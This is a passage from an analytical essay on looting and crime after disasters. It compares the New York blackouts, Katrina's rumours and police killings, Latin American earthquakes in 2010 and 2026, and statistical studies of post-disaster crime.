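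On 13 July 1977, lightning strikes shut down New York City's power system, and electricity was not fully restored until the next day. Police made more than 3,700 arrests amid looting and fires, and losses came to about $300 million. Van Brown (2026), in *Forecasting Crime During Disaster*, argues that the city was already under severe strain. It had nearly gone bankrupt in 1975. Between 1969 and 1979 it lost about half a million jobs, and its poverty rate rose from 14.5 to 20.2 per cent.

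Poverty alone cannot explain the 1977 looting, because the poverty rate remained high until at least 1999 and there was no mass looting in the 2003 blackout. Anger was not new in 1977 either, since Harlem had rioted in the summer of 1964, little more than a year before the 1965 blackout. Van Brown suggests that the combination of strains was different in 1977 and that the social mood was better in 1965, but does not measure either.

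The level of everyday crime fits the three blackouts better. Murders in the city rose from 746 in 1967 to 1,043 in 1969, and its crime rate was even higher by 1977. By 2004 it had about seven murders per 100,000 people, roughly half the 1969 rate. More people in 1977 may have been willing to steal when they saw a chance, as Quarantelli thought they were on St Croix.

The time of day probably mattered as well. The 1965 blackout began at the end of a November working day and the 2003 blackout on an August afternoon, when many shopkeepers were still in their shops and could lock up or stand guard. The 1977 blackout began at about half past nine on a hot night, after most shopkeepers had gone home. But the other two blackouts also lasted into the night, so darkness alone was not enough to start mass looting.

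A man in Harlem told *Newsweek* in 1977, "We made a mistake in '65," and said that this time they would clean up. The mistake he described sounds more like missing a chance to get things than missing a chance to protest.

### Concepción and Acapulco

A magnitude 8.8 earthquake struck Chile on 27 February 2010. Crowds in the city of Concepción looted supermarkets, taking household appliances as well as food. The government imposed a curfew and sent in the army, while residents put up barricades to protect their streets. Milsten and colleagues attribute the looting and violence in Concepción to low trust before the earthquake, and contrast the city with regions that had stronger social ties and much less disorder. Comparing regions struck by the same earthquake is useful, but Concepción is also a large city with many big shops, so looters had more to take and could more easily remain anonymous.

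Hurricane Otis struck the Mexican resort of Acapulco on 25 October 2023, after strengthening so quickly that residents had little time to prepare. Over the next few days people emptied supermarkets and other shops of food and water, and some took televisions and furniture. As on St Croix, poor neighbourhoods stood close to expensive hotels, crime was already high, and the damage was severe.

### Venezuela and Colombia in 2026

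Two earthquakes struck Venezuela on 24 June 2026. By 29 June the authorities had counted at least 1,450 deaths, and tens of thousands of people were missing. The coastal state of La Guaira, near Caracas, suffered the worst damage. *Looting, theft in Venezuela's earthquake zone add to tragedy* (2026), an Agence France-Presse report published by eNCA, describes looting there almost as soon as the shaking stopped.

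The best evidence of looting comes from people who lost property. A 71-year-old woman who rented shops to Chinese merchants said looters had emptied all of them and even taken the wiring. Another family lost clothes, shoes and cooking pots from their home, and a son said people were looting while he and others removed bodies. A photograph shows a man carrying off a box during the looting in the town of Catia La Mar. The evidence that police and soldiers stole is weaker because it comes mainly from social media. In one video, a man orders a soldier and another official out of his home, but they say they were only checking for people inside. Marino Alvarado, a former coordinator of the human rights group Provea, said officials had also looted after the 1999 landslides in the same state. His account makes the new accusations more plausible but does not confirm them.

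Residents were angry that aid was slow and meagre, and many had been poor before the earthquakes. Some helped a pharmacy company clean up one of its looted branches, which then became a clinic.

The start of looting in Cali, Colombia, is much less certain. After a magnitude 7.4 earthquake in August, the mayor, Alejandro Eder, ordered troops into the city and imposed a curfew from 8 pm to 6 am because of information about "possible" looting, as Critica's *Alcalde de Cali ordena militarizar la ciudad tras el fuerte terremoto* (2026) reported on 10 August. That evening President Abelardo de la Espriella said looting had already happened. His government promised more than 1,000 extra personnel by morning, according to El País' *Gobierno anuncia más de 1.000 hombres para reforzar seguridad en Cali* (2026).

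The next day Eder said the night had been calm and asked residents to let the emergency services coordinate rescue and relief (El País, *Alejandro Eder revela cómo transcurrió la noche en Cali tras el terremoto*, 2026). His request suggests that many people were trying to help. The calm may mean that the curfew worked or that there had been little disorder to prevent, and one night is not enough to tell which.

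Better-documented thefts came later. Two weeks after the earthquake, residents of evacuated buildings told reporters that thieves were breaking in, sometimes in daylight. El Espectador's *Damnificados en Cali denuncian saqueos en viviendas evacuadas; alcaldía anunció acciones* (2026) describes thieves breaking down doors with a building's own emergency axes and taking appliances, valuables and safes. El País' *Los estamos cuidando* (2026) reported that by the end of August, 1,200 uniformed personnel were assigned to prevent theft. These thefts look like burglaries of empty homes, which can be serious even when no large crowds take part.

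### Comparing the cases

The table includes New York's two peaceful blackouts, because a condition that was also present there cannot have caused mass looting by itself.

| Case | Damage | Delay of aid | Policing | Inequality | Goods taken | Violence against people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| St Croix, 1989 | Over 90% of homes destroyed or badly damaged | Several days | Police stood by; some joined in | Mostly Black residents, few Black business owners | Food, clothes, appliances | Some, but much exaggerated |
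| St Thomas, 1995 | A quarter of houses destroyed | About a day | None seen at looted shops | Low incomes, high living costs | Stock of tourist shops | No confirmed cases |
| New York, 1977 | Very little | Power back next day | Over 3,700 arrests | High and rising poverty | Mainly consumer goods | Fires endangered residents |
| New York, 1965 and 2003 | Very little | Power back in about a day | Normal police force | Poverty still high in 2003 | Little | No widespread violence |
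| Concepción, 2010 | Severe | Days | Army arrived after looting began | Low trust before the earthquake | Food, appliances | Some, extent unclear |
| Acapulco, 2023 | Severe | Days | Too weak to stop crowds | Poor areas beside resort hotels | Food, water, appliances | Extent unclear |
| La Guaira, 2026 | Much of the state in ruins | Slow and meagre | Troops sent; some accused of theft | Widespread poverty | Shop stock, household goods | No confirmed cases |
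| Cali, 2026 | Some buildings collapsed, others unsafe | Rescue began at once | Curfew and troops on first night | High | Appliances, valuables, safes | No confirmed cases |

### Grievance, need or opportunity?

In the 2019 article, van Brown objected to the idea that disasters are "consensus" situations, in which a community agrees on what matters most, and asked, "For whom is a disaster a consensus?" In van Brown's view, people who were already angry may see the disruption as a weakness in the system that has oppressed them, and loot in protest.

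The objection to "consensus" is a good one, because people can agree that they should dig a neighbour out of the rubble and still disagree about whether to take food and clothes from a shop. This seems to have happened on St Croix. A land surveyor there had lost his home and carried a loaded shotgun because of the looters, but he said he could understand why poor people who had lost everything were stocking up.

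The evidence that looters were protesting is much weaker. Resentment may help explain why looters on St Croix found it so acceptable to target shops, most of which had non-Black owners. But the café owner, the former senator and the guardsmen who took goods do not fit the protest explanation well. Looters in La Guaira emptied shops run by Chinese merchants, but they also took ordinary families' pots and shoes. In 2019 van Brown denied that looters were opportunists. The 2026 article concedes that some crimes are opportunistic, including looting by outsiders and burglary of unguarded property.

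Need explains part of the looting after severe disasters. A painter on St Croix said, "You had to loot to eat," and admitted looting a little himself. But hunger doesn't explain the looting in New York, where the power was out for one night. Even on St Croix, a tourist saw people take televisions and video recorders when they needed food and water. Some looters might have hoped to trade these for necessities, though it seems more likely that they planned to sell them later for cash.

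Unguarded shops are common after disasters and people usually leave them alone, so they are only part of the explanation. Failed policing seems to matter more when it is visible. The Virgin Islands allow a rough comparison because hurricanes devastated the territory in 1989, 1995 and 2017. Mass looting followed in 1989, when aid was slow and police stood by or joined in, and in 1995, when aid was fast but there were no police at the shops. Louis-Charles and colleagues found that in 2017 aid was slow but the curfew and the National Guard came early. The known looting was limited to scattered break-ins. This suggests that policing in the first day or two matters more than how soon supplies arrive, although shopkeepers may also have learned from the earlier storms to protect their stock.

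Mass looting can happen without complete state failure. New York's police were working in 1977 and made thousands of arrests, but there were too many looters to stop. Milsten and colleagues write that inequality, everyday crime, and an ineffective or corrupt police force seem to encourage looting. St Croix had all three. But these conditions are common enough that many places with all of them must have had disasters without mass looting, and nobody has counted those places.

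### How a few looters become a crowd

These conditions do little to explain why looting spreads on one particular night. The American sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 how much can depend on a few people. In a hypothetical crowd of 100, one person will loot whatever the others do. Another will join after seeing one looter, a third after seeing two, and so on, up to a person who will join only after the other 99. The first looter brings in the second, those two bring in the third, and eventually all 100 are looting.

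Now suppose the person who needed to see one looter needs to see two instead. The first person still loots, but nobody follows, because everyone else is waiting for at least two. This change in a single person reduces the number of looters from a hundred to one, even though the rest of the crowd is the same.

Accounts from St Croix fit this pattern. Gangs already involved in theft began the looting, and by the second day people from all parts of society had joined. Seeing others loot without punishment made it seem safer, and as the shelves emptied, people who waited risked getting nothing. A guardsman who told people to go ahead would have drawn in some who would otherwise have stayed out. A few officers at the first shop might have discouraged people from joining, and would have cost much less than 1,100 soldiers four days later.

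Van Brown hopes that measures such as unemployment and past crime will help officials forecast where a disaster will lead to crime. These measures may well show which places are at higher risk. But if small differences at the start can determine whether a crowd forms, mass looting could still break out in one city and not in another that is equally poor and has equally bad police.

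## What happened in New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina?

Hurricane Katrina came ashore on 29 August 2005, and the levees broke, flooding about four fifths of New Orleans. Many of the people still in the city had no car. Tens of thousands ended up at the Superdome, a covered stadium, or the convention centre, with little food or water and no idea when buses would come.

Quarantelli, in his SSRC essay on catastrophes, calls Katrina an "almost textbook case of a catastrophe". The storm also came closer than most American disasters to leaving a city without police. *After Katrina* (2007), a review of the city's criminal justice system, reports that 147 officers abandoned their positions and the storm stranded another 80 at home. Most of the roughly 1,500 officers stayed, but communications had largely failed, and the emergency operators had left their phones as water rose around their building.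 For several days, people in much of the city could not expect anyone to come if they called for help.

### Rumours and confirmed cases

On 2 September the *New York Times*, citing police superintendent Eddie Compass, reported that armed thugs controlled the convention centre and had driven back eight squads of eleven officers each. Other reports told of child rape and multiple murders in the Superdome, and of a gang raping a seven-year-old girl and cutting her throat at the convention centre. *Metaphors Matter* (Tierney, Bevc and Kuligowski, 2006) quotes a commentator who said in late September that the attack on the girl had not happened and that there were no stacks of bodies in the freezer.

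The New Orleans *Times-Picayune* reported on 26 September that officials had recovered six bodies from the Superdome. Four of these people had died naturally, one had died of an overdose and one had apparently committed suicide. Four people were found dead at the convention centre, and only one of them seemed to have been killed by someone else. About 1,000 National Guard military police met no armed resistance when they stormed the convention centre on 2 September.

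The district attorney knew of four murders in the whole city in the week after the storm. New Orleans had 264 murders in 2004, or about five a week, so four was a normal number for the city but a high one for the much smaller population that remained. The count came before investigators established that police had killed unarmed people.

Rape is much harder to count. The head of the police sex crimes unit, who had stayed in the Superdome with his officers, told the *New York Times* that they had made two arrests there for attempted sexual assault and had concluded that the other reported attacks had not happened. But some victims might have had no officer to tell, and buses soon took victims and witnesses to different states. The US National Sexual Violence Resource Center later collected 47 reports of assaults connected with Katrina and Hurricane Rita, which followed in September. Those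 reports cover a much wider area and a longer period than the first week in the shelters. Nobody has a reliable total for that week or for the longer period.

Other research on sexual assault is inconclusive. William Thornton and Lydia Voigt's chapter on "disaster rape" in *Crime and Criminal Justice in Disaster* (Harper and Frailing, 2012) covers women's vulnerability from the storm warning through to reconstruction. A&E describes a 2011 study that found no rise in sexual violence against female students at the University of New Orleans. That study does little to settle whether assaults rose in the shelters, because students are a poor guide to what happened to women trapped there.

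Reports of snipers were also greatly exaggerated, if there was any truth in them at all, according to the University at Buffalo (2005). Some shots may have been signals for help. But Aguirre and Lane report in *Fraud in disaster* that doctors in Tulane Hospital's emergency room told researchers someone had fired at them, and that other witnesses saw people throwing heavy objects from road overpasses. One early report of a shooting was certainly true. An officer, Kevin Thomas, was shot in the head after he confronted suspected looters on 30 August, but he survived. There is no confirmed number of attacks on rescuers or police.

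Reporters had a lot of airtime to fill and few facts. SSRC's *Finding and Framing Katrina* argues that television tends to fill this kind of gap with what people already assume about disasters. According to Constable's *Disaster mythology* (2008), most media reports of looting in New Orleans repeated second-hand accounts. But Compass, the head of the police, and the mayor, Ray Nagin, vouched for some of the worst stories, and a reporter would normally treat a police chief as a good source on crime.

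### From "civil unrest" to "war zone"

Tierney and colleagues read the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Times-Picayune* from 29 August to 11 September 2005. They looked for frames, the general pictures that stories use to make sense of events. In the first days, the papers used a "civil unrest" frame that treated people in the flooded city as rioters. The *New York Times* wrote on 1 September that "looters ran wild", and the *Washington Post* described people floating their spoils away in plastic bins.

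As soldiers arrived, news coverage came to describe the city mainly as a "war zone". National Guard members compared the wreckage with Iraq, and an unnamed military official said the country was now "fighting on two fronts". Louisiana's governor, Kathleen Blanco, had already warned lawbreakers that troops with experience in Iraq had landed with their rifles "locked and loaded". As late as 11 September, the *Times* reported that violence in the convention centre had been worse than earlier accounts suggested.

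Black residents suffered most from this coverage. The captions in one widely circulated set of photographs described African Americans as "looting" goods and white people as "finding" them. Berger (2009) argues in *Constructing crime, framing disaster* that journalists openly disgusted by the government's neglect still criminalised much of the city's population because they followed their usual routines for reporting crime.

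The most serious consequence that Tierney and colleagues describe is that Blanco and Nagin, within three days of the storm, ordered police to pursue lawbreakers instead of doing search and rescue. Blanco had at first put search and rescue ahead of everything else. Tierney and colleagues say that the decision directly affected stranded people's chances of survival, but do not estimate how many died because of it. Their claim is plausible, since people were still trapped in attics and on roofs. The Coast Guard, state wildlife agents and volunteers with boats kept rescuing people.

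By 13 September the military had sent more than 72,000 troops to the Gulf Coast, its largest deployment for a natural disaster in American history. The troops also carried out rescues and delivered relief in several states, so their number doesn't measure how much officials feared looters. The way some soldiers and sheriff's deputies treated residents is better evidence. At the convention centre, military police searched hundreds of evacuees for weapons, drugs and alcohol before sending them back inside to wait for buses. In the flooded neighbourhoods, armed soldiers broke down doors to look for stranded residents, and sheriff's deputies had orders to handcuff people who refused to leave.

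*Metaphors Matter* is a preliminary study. It gives examples that Tierney and colleagues call typical, but doesn't count how often each frame appeared. They also argue that the coverage helped build support for military control of disasters, but their evidence is mixed. A newspaper poll they cite found that only 2 of 38 governors favoured the president's proposal for a larger military role.

They write that there were no solid data on how common looting was, who took part or why, and they accept that New Orleans resembled St Croix after Hurricane Hugo in many ways. People who had lost everything and saw no working government might well have thought they had to fend for themselves. So the study is good evidence that newspapers described looting as if it were a riot, but it cannot show that looting was rare.

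### Looting and help

Eight DRC researchers went to the Gulf Coast in September. Three of them focused on Louisiana and did 64 interviews with evacuees, residents, volunteers and officials between September 20 and 30. Barsky and colleagues report that the interviewees disagreed about basic facts. A police officer stationed at a temporary jail in the railway station said that most looting had happened in the first week, while a city law enforcement official said there had been little looting that week and more after residents returned.

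Officers at the jail had recorded 237 arrests by 28 September. In nearby Slidell, police had arrested only five or six people for breaking into shops and taking luxuries. Barsky and colleagues compare the 237 arrests with the 17,782 thefts and burglaries that New Orleans police recorded in 2004, an average of 48.7 a day, and suggest that looting and similar offences had fallen. But the 2004 figure counts offences, many of which never lead to an arrest, and after Katrina the police had fewer officers to make arrests. The comparison therefore cannot show whether theft rose or fell.

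The interviews are more useful on what people did with the goods. Many of those who admitted taking things, or knew someone who had, said the goods were shared to help others survive. Some residents took trucks from the local water plant without permission and drove around giving out drinking water. This was looting, but it helped other people and does not fit a war of all against all. Other thefts were self-serving. One official said that looters had taken almost everything in some shops.

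In a 2006 article based on the DRC's fieldwork, Havidán Rodríguez, Joseph Trainor and Quarantelli describe how people helped after Katrina. Hotel staff looked after stranded guests, hospital workers improvised when their power failed, and neighbours organised their own rescues. One group of working-class friends, who called themselves the "Robin Hood Looters", found boats, brought stranded neighbours to safety and took food and water from abandoned homes. They agreed not to carry weapons. This agreement, which covered theft as well as rescue, is an emergent norm of the sort Turner and Killian described.

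Other helpers did carry weapons. Tierney and colleagues cite a *New York Times* interview with a man who had brought his fishing boat to rescue people and kept a shotgun beside him. He said that someone had fired shots near him and that he felt he was in a war. He plainly expected some people to attack him but still went out to help strangers, which we would not expect from Hobbes's argument.

The DRC team chose interviewees for what they might know or found them through other interviewees, so it could not estimate how many residents helped others and how many stole. But even a New Orleans law enforcement official who thought he had seen civil unrest begin around the Superdome said that most people had just helped one another and asked for nothing in return.

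### The criminologists' evidence

The criminologists Dee Wood Harper and Kelly Frailing thought that disaster researchers had been too quick to call looting a myth. Their 2012 book repeats police claims that looters raided all but one of the city's drugstores for narcotics and hit every two-storey home in the flooded districts of Lakeview and New Orleans East. The second claim in particular is hard to believe, because the police had no way of checking thousands of empty houses and their chief had spread false stories about the convention centre. The looting and burning of the Oakwood shopping centre, in an area that did not flood, is much better established.

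In *School Kids and Oil Rigs*, Frailing and Harper (2010) used burglary as a stand-in for looting and compared Katrina with the hurricanes of 1947 and 1965. Burglary rates were significantly higher around Katrina than around the earlier storms, both in the month before and in the month after. According to *Hurricanes and Crime*, a summary by the security company Pinkerton, they found that the rate nearly tripled from the month before Katrina to the month after, an increase of almost 200 per cent. The summary also cites research by Leitner and Guo, who found that burglaries rose across Louisiana in September 2005 and then fell back towards normal.

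This is the strongest evidence that theft increased, though a burglary rate can jump when residents leave. Burglary figures again do not show whether people took necessities or valuables. Some people may not have stolen at all, since *Property Crime in Disaster* (Frailing and Harper, 2017) mentions anecdotal reports that some businesses gave their goods away.

Second, the records from the period are poor. Van Brown explains that police filed nearly half of the city's looting complaints under a special code, 21K. Police ordinarily used code 21 for lost or stolen property when it was unclear whether a crime had occurred, and the "K" stood for Katrina. These problems could make the increase look too large or too small, but they probably do not explain away a near tripling.

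Harper and Frailing attribute the looting to the city's long economic decline. Well-paid jobs had been disappearing since at least the mid-1960s, and many of the remaining jobs were badly paid ones in hotels and restaurants. This decline may explain why New Orleans already had more burglary before Katrina than in 1965. It is a weaker explanation for the jump in burglary within a few weeks, because the city was just as unequal in early August, before the storm. Empty buildings, too few police and a sudden shortage of food must account for much of that jump.

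Evacuees from New Orleans had little measured effect on crime in the cities that took them in. *A tale of three cities* (Varano, Schafer and colleagues, 2010) found only modest effects on murder, robbery, rape and three other serious crimes. Aguirre and Lane cite another study, which found that about 250,000 evacuees had no significant effect on Houston's crime statistics. If poor residents had simply been waiting for a chance to steal, one might have expected more crime to follow them. However, the host cities had working police and shops, and the evacuees had free food and shelter, so these results fit both a Hobbesian explanation and one based on need. They do not fit the idea that the disaster had stripped off a veneer of civilisation.

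The timing of the murders counts against Hobbes's claim that people turn on each other without a government. FBI figures cited by Milsten and colleagues show that the city's murder rate dropped immediately after the hurricane, rose for six months, and then returned to its earlier level after July 2006. City Journal's *Baghdad on the Bayou* describes roughly ten weeks of peace before murders were in the headlines again, many of them over drugs or between acquaintances. So violence returned as the residents and the government did, though the peace was also partly due to the city being nearly empty.

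### Quarantelli's reply

Two weeks after the storm, Quarantelli told the *Boston Globe* that there was overwhelming evidence against looting in "the standard natural disaster or technological disaster", as quoted in NewsBusters' *How Much Looting?* (2005). He and other experts expected later investigations to show that the impression of Hobbesian violence in New Orleans was wrong, and they were right about the reported killings in the shelters.

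The word "standard" allowed Quarantelli some exceptions on looting. Van Brown reports that he later called findings of crime after Katrina "dubious", while also suggesting that crime might have occurred because the disaster was atypical. These replies are hard to reconcile. There may be nothing to explain if the findings are dubious, but the second reply treats the crime as real and as an exception that does not count against what researchers had found in ordinary disasters. Quarantelli had put New Orleans on his short list of American disasters with mass looting, and in a 2006 paper he called the looting "atypical and complex but seen before in other catastrophes".

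The second reply is better, because New Orleans had much the same conditions that he had identified on St Croix. But this reply limits the reassuring findings to places without those conditions. It would also become circular if "atypical" just meant any disaster with a lot of looting. Measuring such conditions before a disaster, as Van Brown proposes, would at least make the idea testable.

### Killings by police and armed residents

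The worst violence that courts have confirmed came from people who said they were protecting others or their property. On 4 September, police responded to a radio call about shots fired at officers near the Danziger Bridge. They arrived in a rental truck and opened fire on unarmed people. They killed James Brissette, who was 17, and Ronald Madison, a 40-year-old man with a mental disability, and wounded four others. Officers then invented witnesses and planted a gun.

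In 2011 a federal jury convicted five officers, and the judge sentenced them to 6 to 65 years in prison. Two years later he threw out the convictions because federal prosecutors had posted anonymous comments about the case online. The five pleaded guilty in 2016 and received 3 to 12 years. Five other officers had already pleaded guilty to their part in the cover-up.

Two days before the shootings on the bridge, police officer David Warren shot Henry Glover outside a shopping centre in Algiers, a district across the river that had not flooded. Another officer later burned Glover's body in a car and went to prison for it. Warren admitted firing at Glover and said he had feared for his life, though Van Brown calls the death "still unsolved". A jury convicted Warren of manslaughter in 2010, an appeals court ordered a new trial, and a second jury acquitted him in 2013.

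In Algiers Point, a mostly white neighbourhood in the same district, residents blocked streets and patrolled with guns to keep looters out. On 1 September one resident, Roland Bourgeois, fired a shotgun at three Black men who were walking towards an evacuation point. He wounded all three, and one of them, Donnell Herrington, nearly died from a neck wound. Prosecutors charged Bourgeois in 2010. He pleaded guilty in 2018 and received ten years in prison the following year. The journalist A. C. Thompson, who brought these attacks to wide attention in 2008, found evidence that at least eleven people had been shot in the area, but no court has confirmed that number.

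Early attempts to correct the rumours largely missed these crimes. In October 2005 a sociologist quoted by the University at Buffalo said that most of the mayhem reported by officials and the press never happened. That was true of the stories about Black residents in the shelters, but the truth about the police and the Algiers Point patrols took years to come out. The DRC team had asked people about looting and help, which would not necessarily have led them to a police cover-up.

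National Geographic's documentary series *Hurricane Katrina: Race Against Time*, released for the twentieth anniversary in 2025, covers both the false reports and the armed response to them. One of its five episodes is called "Shoot to Kill". Researchers remain divided. Milsten and colleagues concluded in 2024 that help outweighed harmful behaviour, while Van Brown argued in 2026 that there is strong evidence of looting, burglary, sexual assault and other crime after Katrina.

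### Which version of the Hobbesian model fits?

The convention centre is the best evidence against the strong version of the claim, in which most people fight most others or stand ready to. Thousands of hungry strangers spent days there in the heat with very little policing, and there seems to have been one killing. A general war would have killed many more people. There may have been robberies and assaults that nobody recorded, and many people were certainly frightened.

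The burglary figures support a weak version of the claim that disasters produce a war of all against all, in which theft rises when buildings are empty and the police are overstretched. They do not show that most residents stole, or that those who did would also have attacked their neighbours.

Algiers Point fits Hobbes's account of distrust much more closely. Residents armed themselves because they believed looters were coming, and at least one shot people who had done nothing to him. In the sharing game, such rumours make a person think a stranger is less likely to cooperate, and can make striking first seem sensible even if that estimate is badly wrong. But the patrols trusted their white neighbours and suspected Black strangers. Hobbes's account, which assumes equal and isolated individuals, does not explain why the hostility followed an existing racial line.

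The police killings are even harder to fit into Hobbes's argument, because he expects danger to come from the absence of an authority that can punish. New Orleans police had a record of corruption and abuse long before the storm. Katrina weakened supervision of the officers, who were still armed, and for several days the people they shot at had nobody to appeal to.

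## Do crime and violence rise after disasters?

An invented example shows why crime figures from before and after a disaster are hard to compare. Police in a city of 100,000 people record 50 burglaries a month. Eighty per cent of the residents leave before a hurricane, and the police record 30 burglaries in the month after it strikes. Victims normally report 60 per cent of burglaries, but that month they report only 30 per cent because phones are down and many owners are away.

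| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Residents | 100,000 | 20,000 |
| Recorded burglaries | 50 | 30 |
| Recorded burglaries per 1,000 residents | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Share of burglaries reported | 60% | 30% |
| True burglaries | about 83 | 100 |
| True burglaries per 1,000 residents | about 0.8 | 5 |

Recorded burglaries fall by 40 per cent, but the recorded rate per resident triples. Actual burglaries rise by a fifth, and the actual rate per resident is six times as high as before.

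The number of residents may not be the right denominator. Burglars break into buildings, and most of the buildings are still there, so the risk to an average building has risen by only about a fifth. That figure is more useful to someone deciding whether to evacuate. The rate per resident is a better indication of whether people have turned on one another, although it also includes burglaries by thieves from elsewhere. The near tripling of the burglary rate in New Orleans around Katrina is hard to interpret for the same reason.

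### Studies of many disasters

Studies of single disasters have found rises, falls and no change in crime, so some researchers have turned to records that cover many disasters. They often compare the change in crime in places a disaster hit with the change over the same period in places it didn't hit. This removes the effect of trends common to both, such as a national fall in burglary.

In a study of Florida's counties, Sammy Zahran and colleagues (2009) found that property crime and violent crime tended to fall in the year of a disaster but that domestic violence rose, according to García Hombrados's *The lasting effects of natural disasters on property crime* (2019).

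In *Individual and community behavioral responses to natural disasters*, Berrebi, Karlinsky and Yonah (2021) used county records from across the United States and also found that crime fell in the communities struck. Their data covered more than 10,000 disasters between 2004 and 2015, which together killed over 8,300 people, according to The Forward's *Chaos fosters philanthropy more than crime, Israeli researchers say*. That averages less than one death per disaster, so most were probably too small to overwhelm a county.

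Neighbouring areas that escaped the damage often reported more crime, according to ISRAEL21c's *Charity, not crime, rises when natural disaster strikes*. If thieves moved there from the damaged areas, total crime may not have changed. Comparing the damaged areas with their neighbours would then exaggerate the fall in crime, because crime in the neighbouring areas would have risen. The neighbouring areas also gave more to charity.

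Crime may also have moved within Brisbane, Australia, after a flood in January 2011. The flood inundated more than 15,000 homes (Wickes, 2022, *Community resilience to crime*). In *Disasters and crime*, Zahnow, Wickes and colleagues (2017) compared property crime in 400 neighbourhoods with the levels expected from earlier trends. Property crime rose across the city as a whole, but the increase came from affluent neighbourhoods that had not flooded. The researchers suggest that thieves moved from damaged houses in well-off areas to places where there was still plenty to steal. The findings support both the claim that floods increase crime and the claim that flooded communities do not turn to crime.

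Researchers had also done a baseline survey of more than 4,000 Brisbane residents before the flood. *Neighborhood structure, social capital, and community resilience* reports that 15 months after the flood, residents of flooded communities perceived fewer local problems than residents of communities that had not flooded. This is only indirect evidence about crime, because a flood can make people less likely to regard things like graffiti as a problem.

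### Does the type of hazard matter?

In *Effects of Natural Hazards on Spatio-Temporal Patterns of (Violent) Crime*, Delos Santos, Boyle and colleagues (2025) matched detailed American police records with a database of storms, floods and other hazards. They looked for jumps in the crime rate and changes in its trend after each event, using weekly, fortnightly, monthly and quarterly figures. Crime tended to fall after winter weather and rise after severe thunderstorms. The short-term figures also showed increases after hail and tornadoes, but these did not last.

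The winter result is believable, since snow keeps both burglars and their potential victims at home. The thunderstorm result may partly reflect the season. American thunderstorms are most common in spring and summer, when crime often rises anyway, so the models would need to allow fully for the time of year.

The number of tests is a bigger problem. The published article reports nearly 120 statistically significant coefficients, and an earlier draft reported nearly 200. At the usual threshold, 1,000 tests on noise would produce about 50 significant results, so the number of significant coefficients means little without the number tested. Many of the results would pass a much stricter threshold, so chance is unlikely to explain them all. But some show crime rising and others show it falling. In the draft's monthly models, crime jumped after severe storms in the group with the highest crime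 rates and dropped in the group with the lowest.

Delos Santos and colleagues sorted their data into groups by crime rate before testing whether that rate had changed. A town where crime jumps after a storm may then move into a higher group, which can hide a real effect or create a false one.

The data are also better suited to studying ordinary bad weather than disasters. An event had to cause only $1,000 of property damage to count. In the draft, 15,940 events came from Michigan, 407 from Louisiana, 29 from Mississippi and none from Florida. The models also leave out crimes committed while the event was under way, so the weekly version skips a week and the quarterly version skips three months. The results would therefore miss most looting in the first days.

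*Effects of Natural Hazards on Spatio-Temporal Patterns of Crime*, a policy brief by Jevtic, Gall and colleagues on the same research, reports no increase in crime after catastrophic disasters and advises people to evacuate instead of staying to guard their property. The advice is good because drowning is much worse than being burgled, but the data include so few events from the hurricane coast that they support it only weakly. The brief also links damage of $15 million to $55 million with more crime. In the draft, however, four of the nine significant results on property losses pointed to less crime, as did all the monthly results for violent crime after losses of that size.

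### Ten years after a hurricane

*Do Storms Bring Crime?* (Ghosh 2026) uses crime figures for US counties from 1980 to 2020 to estimate the effects of hurricanes that struck between 1990 and 2010. Minor hurricanes had little effect on crime. Over the decade after a major hurricane, property crime was higher by 8.5 per cent of its earlier average, at an estimated cost of $120 per resident. The effect was larger in poorer counties and in those with less experience of disasters.

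Ghosh attributes the early part of the rise mainly to evacuation orders and to which people moved away, and the later part to falling incomes. The early part is harder to interpret because the crime rate can rise when better-off people leave and do not return, even if nobody who stayed has become more likely to steal. Population figures may also lag behind the departures, which would make the measured rate too low.

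Ghosh's result is compatible with the fall that Berrebi and colleagues found, because major hurricanes are a tiny share of American disasters. It also gives little support to the Hobbesian model. A county with 1,000 thefts a year would have 85 more, which is costly but far from general theft. Police and courts function for most of the decade, and the long decline in incomes is more like the aftermath of a factory closure than a loss of authority.

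### Asking victims instead of the police

García Hombrados studied the effects of Chile's 2010 earthquake using seven annual rounds of a survey, each covering more than 25,000 urban households. The survey included crimes that victims had not reported to the police, which made up about half of the burglaries and similar offences.

The study mainly compared 16 municipalities near the epicentre with 19 far from it. Home burglary fell by 15 to 30 per cent in the hard-hit municipalities relative to the others, and the difference lasted for all four years of the study. Before the earthquake, 7.1 per cent of households there had been burgled in the previous year, so the fall amounts to roughly one or two fewer burgled households per 100. Police records also showed less property crime. García Hombrados attributes the fall to stronger community life, which made it easier for neighbours to agree on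 joint measures against crime, and finds that extra police, the army's deployment and the movement of residents do not explain it.

The same earthquake led to mass looting in Concepción. Crowds looted in 33 municipalities, but they mostly targeted supermarkets and other large shops, and break-ins at occupied homes were very rare. The survey left out shops and asked about a whole year, so low crime during the rest of the year could mask a week of heavy theft. The results are therefore good evidence that the disorder did not lead to a lasting rise in burglary, but they do not show how much people stole in the first few days.

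Households in municipalities far from the epicentre were slightly more likely than those near it to believe the earthquake had increased crime nationally (32 per cent compared with 27 per cent).

Some surveys do link disasters to more crime. *Crimes of the current* (Kalsi, Mackay and colleagues, 2025) matched 412 disaster locations in Kenya with the answers of more than 9,500 people surveyed between 2003 and 2014. People exposed to disasters were more likely to have experienced theft and physical attack, and they feared crime more. In 75 interviews in Baringo, a region that had flooded severely, people also linked the flooding to more crime. The researchers think that stress and changes in what people stood to gain or lose from crime both played a part. Because this evidence does not depend on police records, it is some of the best support for a weak version of the Hobbesian model.

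Police figures from other middle-income and poor countries also tend to show increases in crime. *Do earthquakes increase or decrease crime? (2024)* examines five offences after the Mexican earthquakes of September 2017 and reports that assault rose by 14 per cent and vandalism by 8 per cent. *The impact of natural disasters on crime*, which studies a developing country, finds that crime tends to rise after moderate to large disasters, but less where newspapers had been growing quickly. One possible reason is that a strong press pushes the government to send relief, but this is doubtful because crime was more likely to rise near an election, when politicians also have reason to send relief.

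The 1994 Northridge earthquake in California did not make residents more likely to suffer a violent or property crime over the next two months, according to research that García Hombrados cites. The contrast with Kenya suggests that the reassuring American findings may not apply where the police and the safety net are weaker to begin with.

### Who is watching the house?

Criminologists often explain these differences with routine activity theory, which Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson proposed in 1979. It holds that a crime needs a willing offender, a person or property to target, and the absence of anyone who would prevent it. A disaster changes all three, in ways that can make crime easier or harder. It takes police off the streets and empties houses, but it also ruins goods worth stealing and brings neighbours outside.

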